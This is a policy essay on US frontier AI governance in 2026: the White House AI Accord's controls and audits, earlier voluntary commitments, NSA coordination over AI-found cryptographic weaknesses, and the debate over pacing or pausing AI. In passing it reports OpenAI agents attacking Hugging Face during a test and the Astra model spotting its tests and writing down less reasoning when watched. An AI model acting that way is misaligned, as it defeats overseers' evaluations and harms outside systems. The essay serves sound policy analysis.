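| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
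| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

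The Accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Its main weakness is its audit standard. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, auditors assess whether controls "are operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, an auditor could approve weak controls that work as designed. The auditors also report to the company's board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

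The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it also sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and has no technical standards for auditors to apply. A company that broke its promise might face some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a false public promise to consumers as deception, but the FTC would need to show that the promise misled them. The Accord says "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology evolves, and the companies say they will carry out the steps regardless.

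On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. None comes from the Commerce Department, although the department's CAISI tests AI models. The Force must consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and then report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 going by Crowell & Moring's account of the announcement.

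Kupor has suggested that the government will not rely entirely on the companies' safety claims. In an October interview reported by MeriTalk, he said the Force was considering how officials could verify those claims themselves. Auditors might report to boards while the government kept the ability to check their work and enforce existing law, such as product liability. He opposed a general slowdown because rival countries would not join it.

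The December dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, because from New Year's Day anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the White House statement set no date for finishing an audit. Companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Because the White House calls these standards "internal", each company will probably write its own, so the six auditors would be using six different sets of rules.

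### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House, and nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all 16 had done. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

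The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, which had joined a year after the others, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the ten other companies 41%. The results also varied greatly by subject:

- Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good advertising.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Both got the point for their 2024 testing agreements.
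- Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores it describes are consistent only with the lower figure.
- Watermarking and related ways of marking AI-generated content scored 92%, partly because companies that made no images or audio passed automatically. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 84%.

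These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security and a policy of not discussing it would score zero, and most of the commitments included no promise to publish anything. A high score is also weak evidence that the pledge changed a company's behaviour, since the company might have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this uncertainty to the design of the commitments. They recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as compliance, suit the kind of company that signs them and require a public progress report, for example after six months. The Accord partly follows the first recommendation with its December dates, but it has no comparable reporting requirement.

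Voluntary commitments can also become uncertain when the administration that received them leaves office. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments to Biden, and only some said they would (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft, two of the four highest scorers, declined to comment.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Signatories also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Sixteen organisations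 signed at first and four joined later.

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework as of December 2025. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had a framework that dealt with AI on its devices, and six had published nothing. Those six included Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, one of which is Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that the Chinese signatories had published nothing.

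*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who could make that decision. The researchers acknowledge that aviation is a severe standard for such a young industry. But a company that adopted the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median.

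The promise to stop has weakened most. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and several of the index's seven reviewers share that view, so the grades are open to dispute. The changes to the pledges are easier to verify because they appear in the companies' published policies. The Seoul text let signatories revise their approach if they explained why, but a pledge that lapses when a competitor goes ahead is hard to reconcile with a promise not to deploy "at all".

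### Secret coordination over cryptography

In late 2026 the US government and the leading developers had to handle a discovery that was dangerous to publish because it concerned cryptography that the internet relies on. Most online security depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how the company's model found better attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Those attacks were safe to publish because, according to the paper, they affected no system in use.

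On 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptographic systems, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press report. The agency urged organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods based on different mathematics. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the call the same day. The NSA and two other federal offices said the threat was not yet immediate or widespread. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, separately confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

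Press accounts say the government also tried to slow the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend it, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics describes a milder request to confine the work to small, tightly defined teams that would coordinate with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says the private talks began in the summer. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

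In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They did not mention a request to pause. They argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", which AFP took to mean that the tests were continuing. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop models from helping with new attacks. They also plan to move their own systems to the new cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

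The two accounts are compatible. The companies may have narrowed the work without stopping it, or paused for a time and then resumed. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither the NSA's request nor the companies' reply is public, and the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders also can't check how prompt the reports were.

The informal channel still worked better than the reporting laws would have. SB 53 would not have required a report, because a model that finds a mathematical weakness during a test has not hurt anyone, escaped or deceived its developer. The government learned of the problem anyway and had specialists who understood it. According to VandeHei, the government warned the public sooner than even the companies expected.

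This success depended on companies that already had contacts at the NSA and chose to use them. A startup or a foreign laboratory might have published the method or kept it secret. Congress could extend the benefit to more cases by requiring developers to report any discovery that threatens widely used security systems, and by protecting those reports from disclosure. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether companies are cooperating with the government or being controlled by it. VandeHei compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, although the White House maintains that companies make their own release decisions.

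### Do partnerships replace regulation or prepare for it?

Critics argue, with good evidence, that partnerships let governments appear to act while companies keep control. Wang and colleagues recount that the 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has passed no such rules for frontier models. Trump presented the Accord as self-policing while resisting new safety laws. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly concludes from the Future of Life Institute's index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative.

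Defenders reply that governments can't write good rules for a technology they don't understand, and that they learn about it through partnerships. There is good evidence for this too. Companies were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them, and California and the EU then based legal duties on those frameworks. Given Stelling and colleagues' figure of 54%, a legislature could next require each developer to match the best practices its competitors have already adopted. Crowell & Moring also finds many of the Accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act.

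The reply is stronger for testing agreements than for pledges. CAISI's staff learn more about evaluating models each time they test one, and could use that knowledge to write a standard. The government learns nothing from an auditor who reports only to a company's board. The administration could change this by asking the six companies to publish their auditors' names, the scope of each audit and a summary of the results, as Wang and colleagues' recommendations would suggest.

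Partnerships also cover only the developers that choose to join. The least careful developer has the most to gain from staying out, and its absence puts pressure on the others to relax their precautions. Anthropic gave this pressure as its reason for dropping its promise to stop. Congress could address both problems by making the Accord's four layers a legal requirement for every frontier developer. The six signatories could hardly object to the layers themselves, since they have promised to adopt them whether or not they are required to. They would be more likely to object to penalties and to government access to the audits, neither of which the Accord includes.

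## Can these measures take the place of a pause?

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that the technology was advancing too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, and WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But he did not ask for a pause. By pacing he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that it is.

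People who want a pause think these measures are inadequate, while the White House thinks they go too far. The table lists four positions and their premises, including some that proponents don't state but their arguments require.

| Position | Who argues it | Speed of AI progress | Warning before a disaster | What China would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures short of a pause are enough | Dario Amodei; in a lighter form, Scott Kupor of the White House's Super Intelligence Force | Fast, but rules and safeguards can keep up | Tests and evaluators will reveal most dangers in time | Keep going if the US stops, so the US must stay ahead |
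| They make a later pause possible | Many supporters of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Fast enough that a pause may become necessary | Enough to build the tools first | Join, if each side can check on the other |
| Only a halt will do | Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar, and Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project | Too fast for case-by-case rules | Little or none | Could agree to stop too |
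| They already go too far | President Trump; the AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam | Fast, and worth racing for | The worst dangers are exaggerated | Use any delay to overtake |

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build new ones. The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

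The signatories turned to the government because AI companies face the dilemma that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. A company that slows down while its rivals race loses customers and researchers to them, and it can gain by racing if they slow down. Each company therefore does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

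Companies sometimes stop briefly on their own. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding how good its Astra model was at hacking. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. These delays set the companies back, but they are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

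### The measures closest to a pause

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would show officials how much of AI development is already automated, but it would not slow that development. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Rep. George Whitesides' office describes the bill as a direct response to the employees' statement. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would track how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves and test models for this ability before release. It could also ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

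Those figures would need common definitions. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But in September Anthropic said AI "leads" just over a quarter of its research and development, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (2026). Without common definitions, another company could report whichever measure made it look more cautious. The bill also lets CAISI request the figures from companies that have testing agreements with it, and those agreements are voluntary.

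The SAFE AI Act comes closer to a pause. Under the draft text that Hashim and colleagues quote, CAISI could make companies specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Because companies would specify the bounds, this power would be weak if CAISI had to accept whatever they proposed. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

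Inputs such as computing power are easier to limit than capabilities because officials can measure them. But companies keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company allowed to double its training computation each year would get the effect of a nearly sixfold increase each year. Automated research could speed up these efficiency gains, so the limit would also have to cover the computation that companies use for experiments.

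A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem but would require a reliable way to measure them. In its criticism of OpenAI's federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Regulators would also need to define "meaningful" oversight, since an engineer who approves a thousand AI-written changes a day without reading them is nominally overseeing the work.

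Amodei proposes a simpler measure, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. The wait would exempt safety work, and an agency could extend it. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version on itself. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four self-built generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about 26. The wait would therefore limit a runaway process, but it would barely affect companies that already take months to train a model. This supports the complaint by Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, that progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's proposals.

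### How much could change in 18 months?

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is its timing. The commerce secretary would get emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027, those measures would take effect on 1 September 2028.

Frontier models have changed greatly over similar periods. In February 2026, OpenAI first rated one of its models "high" risk for hacking, and seven months later it gave Astra its top rating, "Critical". In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the best public models took about eighteen months to go from almost no progress on a simulated network attack to completing more than half of it.

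METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, uses a broader measure. It estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a rate that amounts to sixfold growth in 18 months. Task length is only a rough guide to danger. Sixfold may also be too low, because Amodei says that progress has become drastically faster since the summer of 2026.

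Amodei also warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Even if that takes the full 12 months, rules that begin in September 2028 would be a year late. In the meantime, emergency orders could help only against models that officials had already found dangerous.

The delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators and write standards. The EU had to postpone some duties because the standards for them were unfinished. But some of the proposed measures need little preparation. Congress could fix a waiting period in the statute, give evaluators access to the companies and require figures on automated research within a few months, leaving the limits on capabilities until CAISI can measure them. The sponsors may still change the timetable. When Rep. Sara Jacobs's office released the outline in November, her co-sponsor Don Beyer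 said they were seeking more advice on the text.

### Are measures short of a pause enough?

Kupor's version relies mostly on the companies. According to MeriTalk, he told CNBC in October that developers must test products before release and tell the government about problems, and that he expected safeguards to evolve alongside the technology. This works if dangers first appear in mild forms that people can fix, and the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody was hurt, was a warning of that kind. Kupor also relies on existing liability law, but no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions.

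Amodei wants binding law but opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. His September essay adds that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argues that extra time is worth much more now because researchers can learn about these problems from today's models.

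The most demanding of Amodei's five principles would have an agency block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He names no thresholds. If the agency set one just above today's models and no company could show the required safety, the rule would stop all of them, which would amount to a pause. A high threshold or an easy safety test would hardly slow anyone.

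Westover and Sheffield object that nobody can reliably tell what dangers a model will pose. They fear that companies would continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". The testing of Astra supports their concern. Rodriguez says the model recognised about half its tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A law that only required testing would not have prevented the release, but one that required OpenAI to demonstrate safety might have.

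Amodei hopes that evaluators working inside the companies will notice what such tests miss. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but says that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of what evidence would convince the company that it had reached that point. In February, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to stop training, which is a reason to have someone else make the decision.

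### Could they prepare the way for a pause?

A government that wanted to pause AI development would need to know which companies to stop, what they must stop doing and whether they had complied. It would also need legal power to give the order. Registration would supply the list of companies, standards could define the limit, embedded evaluators could check compliance, and a law on emergency orders would begin to provide the legal power. Without this preparation, a president who decided a pause was needed might have to improvise one under export-control law.

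Anthropic made a similar case in June, when it called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* relays a narrower argument from the policy analyst Anton Leicht. He wanted Congress to pass that month's House draft, even though it would override state laws, because it would start building the federal institutions that any stronger policy needs. He argued that waiting for a better bill would lose time.

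The argument depends on recognising when to use the option. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that an extreme acceleration driven by automated research may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. By the time the evidence is clear, AI may be advancing too quickly for governments to organise a pause. Companies and officials will also have reasons to read ambiguous evidence as permission to continue.

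Congress could reduce this risk by choosing a trigger beforehand. For example, it could require CAISI to impose tighter bounds once AI completed a set share of a company's research without human review. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and companies might reclassify work to stay below it, but officials who ignored it would have to explain why.

### The case for a halt

Sanders compares Amodei's plan to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. His bill with Casar would stop advanced AI development until federal rules exist. If Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can reliably assess a model's future dangers, every decision to allow a more powerful one is a gamble. Inspectors would also have an easier job under a halt, because it is easier to confirm that no large training run is happening than to confirm that one is safe.

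The hardest question for supporters of a pause is when it would end. If it would end once regulators had written good rules, they would need the same tests and standards that measures short of a pause rely on. A pause would give researchers time to develop them, but the researchers might not succeed. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years while the industry prepares for safer development, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. If the tests were still unreliable after two years, governments would have to choose between extending the pause and letting development resume despite the risk.

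Chips would also accumulate during a halt. If companies kept building data centres while they stopped training larger models, they could train a much more powerful one as soon as the halt ended. A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States. This would reduce the problem but also limit the capacity for running existing models.

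A pause would delay some benefits, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this seriously. But people could keep using today's models. Rodriguez argues that these alone could transform science and medicine, and Semafor argues that they could support years of economic growth. People would miss only the benefits that require more capable models and would have come during the pause.

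### Does pacing already go too far?

Le Pogam, whose company makes AI video tools, thinks Amodei's plan trusts the regulator too much. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. He also expects large companies to write rules that keep out small ones. His objections are a strong argument against letting one official act in secret, and courts, deadlines and published reasons would answer part of it. But they give less support to leaving the same decisions to a few chief executives, whom voters cannot remove.

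Trump's objection is about competition. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote in September, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. But if AI is that powerful, losing control of it could be as bad as losing the race. Racing also doesn't stop others from stealing the lead. That month, security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and gained access to many of its algorithmic secrets. Anthropic says it postponed its next model partly to improve security. A delay that keeps China from getting a model's weights may preserve more of the American lead than it gives up.

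### Would China carry on?

Kupor makes the competitive argument more carefully, telling CNBC that "there is no magical kill switch somewhere" that would keep adversaries from advancing if the United States slowed down. This is a good objection to a long pause by one country. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's six-week delay equals 12% to 23% of such a lead, while a year-long pause could use up all of it.

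The loss might be smaller than this suggests. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so they could slow down too if there were no new ones to learn from. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and he especially doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. Amodei would also restrict exports of advanced chips to China and limit its remote use of foreign data centres. These measures could allow more time for a slowdown, but they might also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate.

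The more direct reply to Kupor is that a slowdown need not be limited to the United States. "Pacing the Frontier" asks for an international effort, and Amodei's third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, paying attention to whether anyone can verify compliance. He notes in his second essay that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline is much less than an agreed limit on AI development, but it is some evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI safety.

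An agreement would have to work even if someone cheated. Suppose a Chinese company secretly ignored a limit and inspectors took two months to notice. At today's pace, the company would gain roughly two months on rivals that had stopped, and a country with a lead of at least six months would still be ahead. The margin would be much smaller if automated research let the company do a year's work in those two months. Inspectors would therefore need to detect violations before a cheater could catch up.

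Arms control offers one encouraging precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Utah for 13 years and American inspectors lived beside one in Russia, each checking what left the gates. Inspecting AI would be harder because a model's weights fit on a small drive. But training a frontier model requires a large data centre full of scarce chips, which is difficult to hide. Inspectors would still need a way to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

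Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. Five recognised states had them when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American power, especially promises to defend allies, with most of the restraint. Yet nine nuclear states after more than half a century is far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy feared by the 1970s. Even if American power deserves much of the credit, the United States also has leverage over AI through its control of advanced chips. The treaty's record is a better argument against relying on signatures alone than against seeking an agreement.

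### What do Americans want?

Most Americans are uneasy about how fast AI is developing, but their support for any policy depends on the alternative a pollster offers. The table compares condensed versions of questions from surveys covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

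| Survey | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Required safety measures and approval before deployment, or no regulation | 73%, 7%; 20% unsure |
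| AI Policy Institute, same survey | A ban on developing more powerful AI, or no regulation at all | 48% ban, 18% no regulation |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |

The AI Policy Institute's survey shows the effect most clearly, because the same people answered both questions. Required safety measures were much more popular than a ban, even though the alternative in both questions was no regulation. The Data for Progress question combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so it can't show how many people would support the pause alone. None of these questions offered a choice between a pause and strict regulation.

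The AP-NORC result doesn't measure support for any policy, since someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose government action. But in the same survey, about eight in ten adults said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about competition, and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats.

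A newer poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, Hashim and colleagues reported in December. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in the November midterms said AI and data centres heavily influenced their vote. That gives the new Congress a reason to act, but "AI and data centres" covers electricity bills and jobs as well as catastrophic risk, so the result is weak evidence about whether those voters wanted a pause.
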